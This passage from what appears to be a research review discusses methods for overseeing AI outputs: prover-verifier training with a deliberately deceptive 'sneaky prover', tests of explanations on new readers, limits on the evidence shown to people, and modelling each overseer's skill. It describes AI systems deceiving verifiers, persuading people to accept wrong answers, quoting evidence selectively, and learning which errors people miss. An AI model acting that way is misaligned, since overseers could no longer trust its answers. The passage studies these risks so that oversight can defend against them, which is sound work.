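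The sneaky prover is part of a defence, because the verifier trains on its deceptive solutions before anyone relies on the verifier. Larger verifiers resisted these attacks better. But the attacks came from models that the researchers had trained for this purpose, and a more capable system might still find another weakness.

Another reply is to test the system's explanations on people and other readers who had no part in training. If the system has only learned the quirks of one small model, its explanations should lose their advantage with different readers. The helpful prover passed this check in Kirchner's main test with people. Kim and Lee's translator has not yet been tested this way. The test should include wrong solutions as well as right ones, since a persuasive system would make people more willing to accept both.

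Designers can also limit what the overseer sees. In Jain's study, the evidence was verbatim quotations without a verdict, and people did not become less accurate when the AI was wrong. An AI could still choose its quotations selectively, so this limit reduces the opportunity for persuasion but does not remove it.

### Does any method model the overseer's skill?

None of the oversight methods in these studies explicitly models the overseer's skill, as Maia models a chess player of a given rating. The small verifier in prover-verifier training comes closest in purpose, but Kirchner and colleagues trained it to predict which solutions were right, not how people would judge them. Its small size was a rough substitute for a person's limits. The researchers used their 15,983 human judgements only for evaluation, but these could also help train a model of which errors people miss.

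The selection rules in the other studies use little information about the people. Jain's rule uses only the AI's confidence. Xu's rules can also use a person's stated confidence, but they convert it into a probability of being right in the same way for everyone. Two people who both report 80% confidence count equally, even if one is usually right and the other usually wrong. One of Shi's rules predicts whether the people's majority answer is right from the confidence of both sides, without a separate estimate for each person.

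A model of individual skill would need many judgements by the same person, and would need updating as that person improved, as Jain's raters did. It could then be used to send doubtful cases to people likely to notice the error, or to show evidence only to those it helps. Researchers could test this by comparing it with a rule that treats all raters alike, on errors from AI systems that were not used to build the model. Using the model to assign cases would be safer than using it in the reward for the AI under review, which could also teach that AI which errors people overlook.
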